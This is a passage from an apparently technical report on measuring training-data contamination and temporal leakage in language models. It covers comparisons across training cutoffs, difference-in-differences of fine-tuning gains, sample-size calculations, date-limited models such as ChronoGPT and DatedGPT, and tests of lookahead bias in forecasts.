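Another way to remove differences in difficulty is to keep the questions fixed and vary the model's cutoff. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) did this with a family of models trained up to different years. If copies of a benchmark had leaked into the training data, models with cutoffs after its release should have assigned higher probability to the correct answers, but they did not.

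This comparison is much harder with ordinary released models, because newer models are usually also better. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried it with 69 models and found that the few that predated the benchmarks were old and weak. On the math benchmark GSM8K, the estimated effect of exposure changed sign depending on how they weighted the questions.

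### The same papers with different questions

Even with comparable papers, the result depends on how the team turns them into questions. For *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) started from 20,277 arXiv papers in mathematics and physics, posted over 26 months up to June 2025. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to write questions from the theorems, each with a single answer that takes more than five steps to reach. After filtering and a manual check, 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers remained.

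The comparison covered eight models from four developers, with cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. Accuracy was on average 2.19 points higher after the cutoff (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78), even though the earlier papers were on arXiv and might have been in the training data. In physics, all eight models scored higher after the cutoff. In mathematics, six did, while Llama 3.3 70B fell by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5.

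The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 combinations of model and subject as independent, even though every model in a subject answered the same questions. If the later questions happened to be easy, all the scores would rise together. The published interval implies a standard error of about 0.7 points. For one model with 30% accuracy and the questions split evenly, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. The true figure lies between these, so the rise may be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that arXiv may also have received more trivial papers in recent years. Under either explanation, scores did not generally fall after the cutoff.

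They then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing five meaningful terms from each abstract. With papers from RealMath, an earlier benchmark that had also shown no fall on questions written by a model, scores now dropped after the cutoff. The falls were smaller on 400 of their own papers. These are the changes in accuracy when another model judged the answers:

| Papers | Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change |
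|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMath | GPT-4o mini | 33.86% | 30.03% | −3.83 |
| RealMath | Llama 3.1 405B | 48.14% | 42.89% | −5.25 |
| RealMath | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.07% | 41.53% | −3.54 |
| *Test of Time* | o4-mini | 49.70% | 49.00% | −0.70 |
| *Test of Time* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.00% | 37.70% | −2.30 |
| *Test of Time* | Llama 4 Scout | 34.20% | 32.70% | −1.50 |

The last three rows matter most, because these models scored higher after the cutoff on the multi-step questions from the same collection. But none of the three drops is convincing on its own. With 2,000 blanks divided evenly between the two periods, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points if the blanks were independent. Blanks from the same abstract aren't independent, so the true error is probably larger. New terminology in the later abstracts could also lower the missing-word scores.

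Rewriting existing questions had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues used o4-mini to change the names, settings and test values in 400 LiveCodeBench problems while keeping the solution method. GPT-4o and GPT-4 then no longer showed a clear fall in scores after the cutoff. For multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia, they rewrote the question and kept the answer options. The change in score after the cutoff went from −2.65 points to −0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from −1.04 to +2.81 for GPT-4, and from −7.59 to −4.99 for GPT-4o mini.

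The difference between scores on the original and rewritten questions is more informative than either score alone, because both versions cover the same events. The original wording seems to have raised scores by 2 to 4 points more before the cutoff than after it. GPT-4o mini's score on the rewritten questions still fell by 5 points after the cutoff. The model may have learned the facts themselves from the news, or the later events may have been harder.

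### What a missing fall can show

Zhang and colleagues also examined 40 arXiv papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2 7B, and wrote a fill-in-the-blank question and a multi-step question for each. For each question, they then used influence functions to rank 10,000 training documents. These functions estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document counted slightly more in training.

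The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and in the top three for all of them. For the multi-step questions, the figures were 17.5% and 25%. Some of this gap is expected, because a fill-in-the-blank question contains most of the abstract and so shares a lot of text with the paper. But 17.5% is still well above the 0.01% expected from a random ranking, so the paper seems to have affected the answers to at least some multi-step questions.

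If scores don't fall after the cutoff, the model may still have read every one of the earlier papers, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If the questions from before and after the cutoff are equally hard and the test is large enough, the lack of a drop shows that exposure gave little advantage on this kind of question. That is useful to someone who only wants to know whether a benchmark score is inflated, but it doesn't show that the earlier papers are new to the model.

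Rewriting doesn't reliably remove the advantage either. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) deliberately trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions each. Relative to questions left out of training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 on paraphrases the models had never seen. This exposure was more recent and concentrated than ordinary exposure, but a team that rewrites its questions and no longer sees a drop in scores after the cutoff still shouldn't assume that the model has stopped benefiting from what it memorized.

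The more serious problem for a fine-tuning team is that comparing scores on the base model alone can miss exposure that shows only after fine-tuning, as it did in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments.

### Comparing gains instead of scores

The remedy is to test the model on both sides of the cutoff before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the gain on the later questions from the gain on the earlier ones gives a difference of differences:

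$$D = (F_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{before}}) - (F_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{after}}),$$

where $B$ is the base model's accuracy and $F$ the fine-tuned model's. Suppose a team has 1,000 questions on each side and gets these results:

| | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52% | 46% |
| Fine-tuned model | 66% | 55% |
| Gain | 14 points | 9 points |

Here $D = 14 - 9 = 5$ points. The base model's 6-point gap may come from exposure, harder questions or both, but it drops out of the calculation. The team should report the 9 points as the effect of fine-tuning. If it had pooled all 2,000 questions, it would have reported 11.5 points.

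$D$ estimates how much exposure distorts the gain on the earlier questions. A positive value suggests that fine-tuning brought out stored answers, and a negative value suggests that the model could already recall them without fine-tuning.

In a knowledge experiment, the team fine-tunes the model on papers from both sides of the cutoff in a single run and tests it on all of them. In a skill experiment, all the fine-tuning papers should be older than both sets of test questions, so that leakage from the fine-tuning set doesn't affect $D$.

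The estimate assumes that, without exposure, fine-tuning would have raised both scores by the same amount. This is a weaker assumption than equal difficulty, but it can still fail. Raising a score from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5, while the same multiplication raises a score of 80% to only 86%. If the earlier questions were the easier ones, starting at 80%, $D$ would be about −4 points even without exposure. It is therefore best to match the two sets of questions on difficulty, measured with models that have seen neither set.

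The team can test the assumption in two ways. It can split the later questions by date and check that the gains on the two halves are about equal. It can also fine-tune an older model whose cutoff precedes both sets and check that $D$ is close to zero.

Opoku and Banahene's experiment shows why a comparison group is useful. Fine-tuning made their version of Qwen2.5-1.5B worse at arithmetic in general, lowering its accuracy by 9 points on questions it hadn't been trained on. Without those questions for comparison, the 24-point advantage on the leaked questions would have looked like a rise of about 15 points. Opoku and Banahene also warn that training on some questions can change the answers to others. If reviving the model's memory of earlier papers also helps it with later ones on the same subject, both gains rise and $D$ comes out too small.

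### How many questions a three-point gap requires

Kocyigit and Yildirim's exposed models were mostly 2 to 4 points ahead after fine-tuning, so a team would want to detect a $D$ of about 3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends working with the change on each question when two models answer the same questions, as the base and fine-tuned models do here. The change is 1 if the answer went from wrong to right, −1 if from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise.

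Suppose 17% of the answers improve and 8% get worse, for a gain of 9 points. The variance of the change is $0.25 - 0.09^2 \approx 0.242$. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level, it has to be 2.8 times its standard error, so each side needs

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.242 \times 2.8^2}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

questions, or 8,400 in total. Treating the two models' scores as independent would roughly double this. The simple comparison of one model's accuracy before and after the cutoff needs about 4,400 questions a side if accuracy is near 50%. With the 1,643 questions in *Test of Time*, a single model's fall would have to be about 6 points for an 80% chance of detection.

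Several questions about the same paper provide less information than the same number about different papers. With five questions per paper and a correlation of 0.2 between their changes, the number of questions required grows by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.2 = 1.8$, to about 7,600 from 1,500 papers on each side of the cutoff. The correction can be larger, as on one reading benchmark where Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error.

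Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise. In Miller's example, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score. The reduction could be greater for changes in score on the same questions, since much of the variation in difficulty between questions cancels out.

More questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Opoku and Banahene trained each of their four models four times, and the effect on the leaked wording varied by 8 or 9 points between runs of the same model. If $D$ has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, averaging four runs still adds a standard error of 1 point. Even with 4,200 questions on each side, the smallest gap the team could reliably detect would then be about 4 points.

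A team with only 500 questions, 250 on each side, would need a gap of about 12 points, far larger than the effect it is looking for. It would do better to write all 500 about papers from after the cutoff. The team could then measure the gain on unseen papers directly, with a standard error of about 2 points, but not how much exposure inflates the gain on older papers.

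## Models trained only on text up to a fixed date

Comparing scores or gains across a cutoff only works if enough papers have come out since, which may not be true of a small journal. Some teams also need older papers, for example to test whether a model could have predicted from the literature of 2015 what a field found over the next five years. Every strong model has probably already been trained on those findings. A date-limited model, trained from scratch only on text available before a fixed date, avoids this problem, but the existing ones are small and weak. Researchers have therefore often tried the cheaper option of telling a strong model to ignore what it learned about later years.

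### Telling a model to ignore what came later

In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested such instructions on several tasks, including one on scientific papers. They gave each model a computer science topic and a pretend date, such as July 1, 2014, and asked for that year's notable papers. A program then dropped titles that didn't exist and looked up when the others first became available. Any paper that appeared on or after the pretend date counted as a leak.

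| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretended date only | 82% | 66% | 78% |
| With an instruction to use nothing later | 86% | 81% | 77% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 86% | 73% |
| With one worked example | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| With a check by the model of its own answer | 81% | 40% | 39% |

These rates seem to count lists with at least one late paper, since every percentage matches a count out of 98 or fewer, and there were 98 topics. If each paper on a list of five has a 27% chance of being late, about 80% of lists will contain a late one. The models therefore ignored the date less often than the table appears to show, and asking for papers from the whole year probably didn't help. But even with the best prompt, more than a third of the lists contained a late paper.

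A low leakage rate doesn't always mean the instruction worked. When GPT-4o predicted share prices a year ahead, an explicit instruction cut its leakage rate from 87% to 7%, but its average distance from human analysts' forecasts grew from 72 to 491 dollars, so it was often avoiding the memorized price by giving an implausible one.

Instructions work worst when later knowledge affects the answer without being the subject of the question. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to pretend it is 2018 and say when the Tokyo Olympics will take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them. On such questions, three models changed their answers as instructed 19.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% for direct questions about facts such as who is president. Models trained to reason before answering did better, with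 DeepSeek-R1 at about 70% and OpenAI's o3 at about 50%. Predicting a research result is more like the Olympics question, because a model can draw on later work in the field without mentioning it.

Better prompts help somewhat. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their pretended cutoff, then recall a relevant fact with its date. On questions like the Olympics one, this raised GPT-4o from 51% to 66% correct and Llama 3.3 70B from 39% to 59%. All the models could answer these questions correctly without a pretended cutoff, so the remaining errors are not due to missing knowledge.

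Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that lower scores under such a prompt wouldn't prove that the model had set its knowledge aside. Let $\theta$ be the weights of a model trained on all available text, and $\theta_t$ the weights that the same training would have produced from text up to date $t$. The team wants the forecast that $\theta_t$ would make, but it only has $\theta$. A correct forecast from $\theta$ could come from skill or memory, and a poor one could come from real or simulated ignorance. Fine-tuning the model to forget has the same weakness, because the model may only have learned to withhold the answer.

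Their experiment shows that telling a model to ignore what happened after a given date has little effect. They told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right for 97.6% of the quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after. For quarters after its real cutoff of October 2023, it was right only 40% of the time. The 40% is imprecise because there were only a few such quarters, but the first two figures are hard to explain without memory.

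Removing names and dates from the input is not reliable either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the companies, places, dates and numbers in earnings call transcripts, and GPT-4o still identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A model may recognize a paper from its methods just as easily, even without the title and authors.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of such instructions on forecasting questions. It tested nine models on 201 questions whose outcomes came before every model's cutoff and 276 whose outcomes came after. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap. Part of the remaining 52% could be because the later questions were harder, which is possible in any comparison across a cutoff.

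The researchers therefore also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had probably read the outcomes, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204, even though it did about as well as DeepSeek on later questions. This is good evidence of leakage. Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the leakage, because almost 99% of the reasoning written by models trained to reason contained no reference to later information. Those models also had larger gaps than the others.

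### Building a date-limited model

The builders of a date-limited model have to keep later text out of both pretraining and post-training. For pretraining, they can filter documents by publication date or by the date a crawler collected them. Publication dates are closer to what a researcher wants, but they can be wrong, and someone may have edited the page since. A crawl date is safer, because a copy saved in 2015 can't contain anything written in 2016.

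Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, used crawl dates to set training cutoffs. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They trained each model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, which took roughly 2,000 hours on A100 GPUs. A team using these models should assume that each model's training data covers the whole of its cutoff year.

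*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) builds on ChronoGPT, an earlier series of models with training cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT's pretraining data came from web snapshots, archived news and scientific literature, filtered by publication date.

Post-training data is harder to keep free of later knowledge. Most public instruction data is recent, and the people or models that wrote it may have used later knowledge in ways that are hard to spot. He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each example and decide whether it contained anything that was unknown or unimportant before 2000. They kept about 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 passed with full confidence, and used the same set for every cutoff year. This method is simple, but even the 2024 model learned to follow instructions from examples limited to the knowledge of 1999.

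For DatedGPT, Yan and colleagues instead made about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs per year from that year's own pretraining documents. One model selected suitable documents and another turned them into questions and answers. The second model could use only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions, and a script rejected any pair that broke the rule. The rule keeps out new names and terms. But a recent model selected the documents, and it may have favored subjects that became important later, though this hindsight bias is probably mild.

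### Checking that nothing later got in

He and colleagues tested the ChronoGPT-Instruct models by asking them to complete a list of US presidents and six sentences about major events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Within their training periods, the models correctly completed 76 of 80 prompts about events and 67 of 83 about presidents. They gave no correct completions about anything after their cutoffs.

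The result rules out a large leak, but it's a weak test for a small one. All the versions with cutoffs from 2015 to 2024 answered "George W." for the president who took office in 2009, although their training data must have mentioned Barack Obama many times. A model that misses a fact that common could also fail to name a later president even if a few hundred misdated documents had got into its training data. He et al. acknowledge that misdated documents can get in, for instance when software assigns the wrong date to a scanned document. GPT-4.1 may also have passed some instruction examples that it should have rejected.

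Yan and colleagues measured perplexity on company news headlines from each quarter. The 2020 model's perplexity reached a turning point around the cutoff and then rose steadily, and the other models followed the same pattern. As with effective cutoffs, this test shows where most of the training text ends but could miss a small amount of later text.

A more useful check would be to search the training data for the test papers' titles and distinctive sentences. If the data were filtered by crawl date, the team would mainly be looking for preprints and conference abstracts that were online before the cutoff.

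### What the date limit costs

Date-limited models are much weaker than the models most teams want to fine-tune. In an automatic comparison of answers, ChronoGPT-Instruct beat Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat only 13% to 17% of the time, depending on the cutoff year. The Qwen model is similar in size but had trained on about 31 times as much text. DatedGPT's answers beat ChronoGPT-Instruct's 81% of the time.

A third series, PIT, has 4 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. Yan and colleagues tested the 2024 version of each series on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

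| Series | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 1.55 billion | 70 billion | 24.8% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 23.7% |
| PIT | 4 billion | 1 trillion | 23.1% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Models that score at that level may still know something, since small models often can't handle the multiple-choice format. But a team that gave them multiple-choice questions about papers would probably learn very little.

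Size and training data explain most of this weakness. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens would take about a hundred times the computation of one DatedGPT model, or roughly 200,000 hours on the same GPUs. The team would have to train another model for each additional cutoff.

### Measuring the advantage of later text

A series of models with many cutoff dates lets researchers compare models that differ mainly in how recent their training text is. Yan and colleagues did this with 61,290 sets of company news headlines from 2014 to 2024. Each model labeled the news good, neutral or bad for the company's share price, and the researchers scored these labels as 1, 0 or −1.

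For each headline, let $s^f$ be the score from the model whose cutoff was the year before, and $s^b$ the score from the 2024 model, whose training text covers the period in which the share price moved. They then fitted

$$R = u\,s^f + v\,(s^b - s^f) + C + D + e.$$

Here $R$ is the share's return on the next day, $C$ and $D$ allow for differences between companies and between dates, and $e$ is noise. If the later text gives the 2024 model no advantage, $v$ should be zero. For the instruction-tuned models, $v$ was clearly positive. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the scores was associated with a return 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) higher.

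Economists call this advantage lookahead bias, their name for temporal leakage. Some of it might arise because the 2024 model is better at reading headlines, since it scored slightly higher than the earlier models on general benchmarks. Yan and colleagues consider this unlikely. Comparing the 2015 and 2018 models on headlines from 2020, which neither can have seen, would test this directly. If the 2018 model also had an advantage there, leakage couldn't explain it.

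The ChronoGPT models showed no significant advantage in the same test, but they also predicted returns poorly. He and colleagues tried to estimate how much predictive ability remains without leakage by comparing the Sharpe ratios of ChronoGPT-Instruct and ordinary models. The Sharpe ratio is a trading strategy's average return divided by how much its returns vary. ChronoGPT-Instruct reached 0.95 and Llama 3.2 3B reached 1.76, so they conclude that at least 54% of the predictability remains. But Llama 3.2 1B reached only 0.38, even though its training text ran much later than that of most ChronoGPT models. Differences between model families can therefore be larger than the effect of leakage, so comparisons within one family are easier to interpret.

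### Testing whether forecasts depend on recall

Someone who has only an ordinary model can test whether its forecasts are better for outcomes it seems to remember. In Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, the first step is to give the model a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, with no news at all. The model has to say whether the share price went up or down that day, or answer "unknown". The researchers add the probabilities of the first two answers,

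$$\mathrm{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}},$$

and call the sum the lookahead propensity. It is close to 1 if the model readily commits to an answer and close to 0 if it says it doesn't know.

For example, on July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by about 318% the next day. Given only the company, ticker and date, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up". A correct forecast from the original headline would therefore be poor evidence that the model can interpret news.

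The second step is to ask the model for a forecast $\hat\mu$ from the actual headline and fit

$$Y = \beta_1\hat\mu + \beta_2\,\mathrm{LAP} + \beta_3(\mathrm{LAP}\times\hat\mu) + \epsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome. A positive $\beta_3$ means that forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger, which suggests that the model is using its memory.

Gao and colleagues found this in 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. On average, a forecast one step more favorable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This difference was about a third larger when LAP was one standard deviation higher. They found the same but weaker pattern when the model used earnings calls to predict companies' investment.

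Heavy news coverage could produce a positive $\beta_3$ without any leakage, because it makes a day easier to remember and that day's headlines may also be more informative. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff, and $\beta_3$ was no longer significant. However, this control has only 7,568 headlines, and LAP was below 0.0001 for every company and day, so there were no days of strong recall to compare with the rest. The drop in LAP is better evidence, because it shows that the measure depends on whether the model could have read the outcome.

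The test could also work for papers. A team that wants a model to predict trial results from a description of the methods could first give it only a trial's name and date and ask for the result, allowing "unknown" as an answer. It should then check whether the predictions are better for trials whose results the model seems to have memorized. The team should ask the recall questions both before and after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can make stored findings easier to recall.

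### Why chance is the wrong baseline

A model that has never read the answers can still beat chance if it has some idea of what is likely. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured how well such guessing works. They asked models whether the first official estimate of US economic growth was above or below 2% in each of the 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, giving only the quarter in the prompt.

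They scored the answers by AUC, which here is the probability that a model leans more toward "above" for a random quarter of strong growth than for a random quarter of weak growth. Random answers again get 0.5.

A vague preference for one period is enough to beat 0.5. Suppose 35 of 50 quarters in one period had strong growth, compared with 20 of 50 in another. A model that always leans toward "above" in the first period, and knows nothing about the individual quarters, has an AUC of

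$$\frac{35}{55}\cdot\frac{30}{45} + \frac12\left(\frac{35}{55}\cdot\frac{15}{45} + \frac{20}{55}\cdot\frac{30}{45}\right) \approx 0.65.$$

The first term covers pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the second covers ties, which count as half.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore included models trained only on text from before the outcomes. For the main baseline, they put each question to the ChronoGPT version with a cutoff at the end of the previous year. They also used fixed versions of ChronoGPT and a simple rule based on earlier growth.

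| Model | Could have read the outcomes | AUC, 2000–2024 | AUC, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule based on earlier growth | No | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| ChronoGPT, previous year's version | No | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 version | Up to 2011 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 version | Nearly all | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Nearly all | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Nearly all | 0.79 | 0.73 |
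| OLMo 2 7B | Nearly all | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | Nearly all | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that guessing alone can produce an AUC of up to about 0.64. That figure comes from the 2011 version of ChronoGPT, which could have read the outcomes of 47 of the 100 quarters. It scored about 0.6 on the quarters after its cutoff. The 2015 and 2019 versions scored 0.66 and 0.70 after their own cutoffs, but on only 37 and 21 quarters, so the exact limit is uncertain. An AUC above 0.5 is clearly not always due to memory.

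Six of the seven modern models still scored higher than the main baseline after correction for multiple comparisons. They seem to have memorized which years had strong growth. Whether they memorized individual quarters is unclear, because few years had both strong and weak quarters.

The main baseline is also much smaller than most of the modern models, so part of the difference could come from better guessing. The modern models scored 0.02 to 0.19 higher than the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose training text could have included nearly all the outcomes, but none of these differences was significant after the correction. It is still unclear whether the larger models have memorized more than the small one.

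A second set of questions shows that a model can score well above chance without remembering the answers. The researchers gave models the dates on which the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the FOMC, changed its target rate, and asked whether the committee had raised or lowered the rate. The modern models scored between 0.64 and 0.95. DatedGPT scored 0.79 when each question went to a version with a cutoff before the rate change, which can't have known the answer. Nobody knows what it was relying on, and the researchers drew no conclusion from these questions.

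They also tested whether membership scores can be used to identify which FOMC documents a model has read. On fixed versions of ChronoGPT, documents from before the cutoff usually had a lower average token probability than later ones, which made them look less familiar. This happened because the committee's language had changed over the decades, so the scores separated documents by period.

OLMo 2 allowed a better check, because a public index covers the text from its first stage of pretraining. For each document, the researchers searched for up to three 14-word passages that no earlier FOMC document contained. They found 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and none from 2023 on. The latest document matched was a statement from November 2, 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. The second stage, which the index doesn't cover, may still have included later FOMC text.

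Among documents of the same type and year, the membership score Min-K% separated those in the index from the others with an AUC of 0.54, which could easily be chance. Across all the documents, its AUC was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter model, mostly because it distinguished short policy statements from meeting minutes, and the index contains many more of the statements.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether a model's memory of outcomes improves an economic forecast. They had each model read the latest FOMC document, then added the model's assessment to a statistical forecast of current growth. For models that could have known the outcomes, the change in forecast error relative to the main baseline ranged from a 0.9% increase to a 3.4% reduction. Because the test covered only 50 quarters, it could reliably detect only reductions of at least 8.8% to 13.1%. The direction of the effect also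 depended on whether they left out 2020 or 2021.

This doesn't conflict with the clear advantage that Yan and colleagues found, since they had more than 61,000 observations of a different outcome. But it does mean that a forecast comparison on a small sample, such as 50 test papers, can't show that a model is free of leakage.

### Using a date-limited model in a fine-tuning study

The simplest way to use a date-limited model is as a baseline for the test questions. The team gives the same questions to its base model and to a model whose training text predates the papers. If the date-limited model scores 62% on a test where random guessing would score 50%, then a model can gain those 12 points without having read the papers. The base model may score higher still because it is more capable, so the team can't attribute the whole remaining difference to exposure.

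The questions have to suit a small model. Asking it to choose between a real abstract and one with an altered result would probably work better than multiple choice. The small GPT-2 models that Luo and colleagues trained on older neuroscience papers did well on this kind of test.

A date-limited series can also show how exposure changes the gain from fine-tuning. Suppose a team fine-tunes the 2017 and 2024 versions of DatedGPT on the same papers, half from 2018 and half from 2025, and tests both models on the papers' findings. The 2025 papers are new to both models. The 2018 papers are new only to the 2017 model, provided none of them had a preprint.

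| | 2017 model | 2024 model | Difference in gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2018 | 58% → 66% | 61% → 73% | 4 points |
| Papers from 2025 | 57% → 64% | 58% → 66% | 1 point |

The 2024 model gains 4 points more than the earlier model on the papers from 2018. It also gains 1 point more on papers that neither model has read, so it is probably slightly better at learning from papers. That leaves about 3 points that could be due to having already read the 2018 papers. The team would need thousands of questions to measure such a small effect, but it could use every paper from 2018 to 2023, many more than have appeared since a new model's cutoff.

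The result wouldn't apply directly to a larger model. DatedGPT was trained on educational web pages, which probably include fewer full papers than the training data of a model whose developer collected academic PDFs. Larger models also tend to memorize more. Three points therefore probably underestimates what exposure could add for a stronger base model, and the team should not correct that model's gain by subtracting it.
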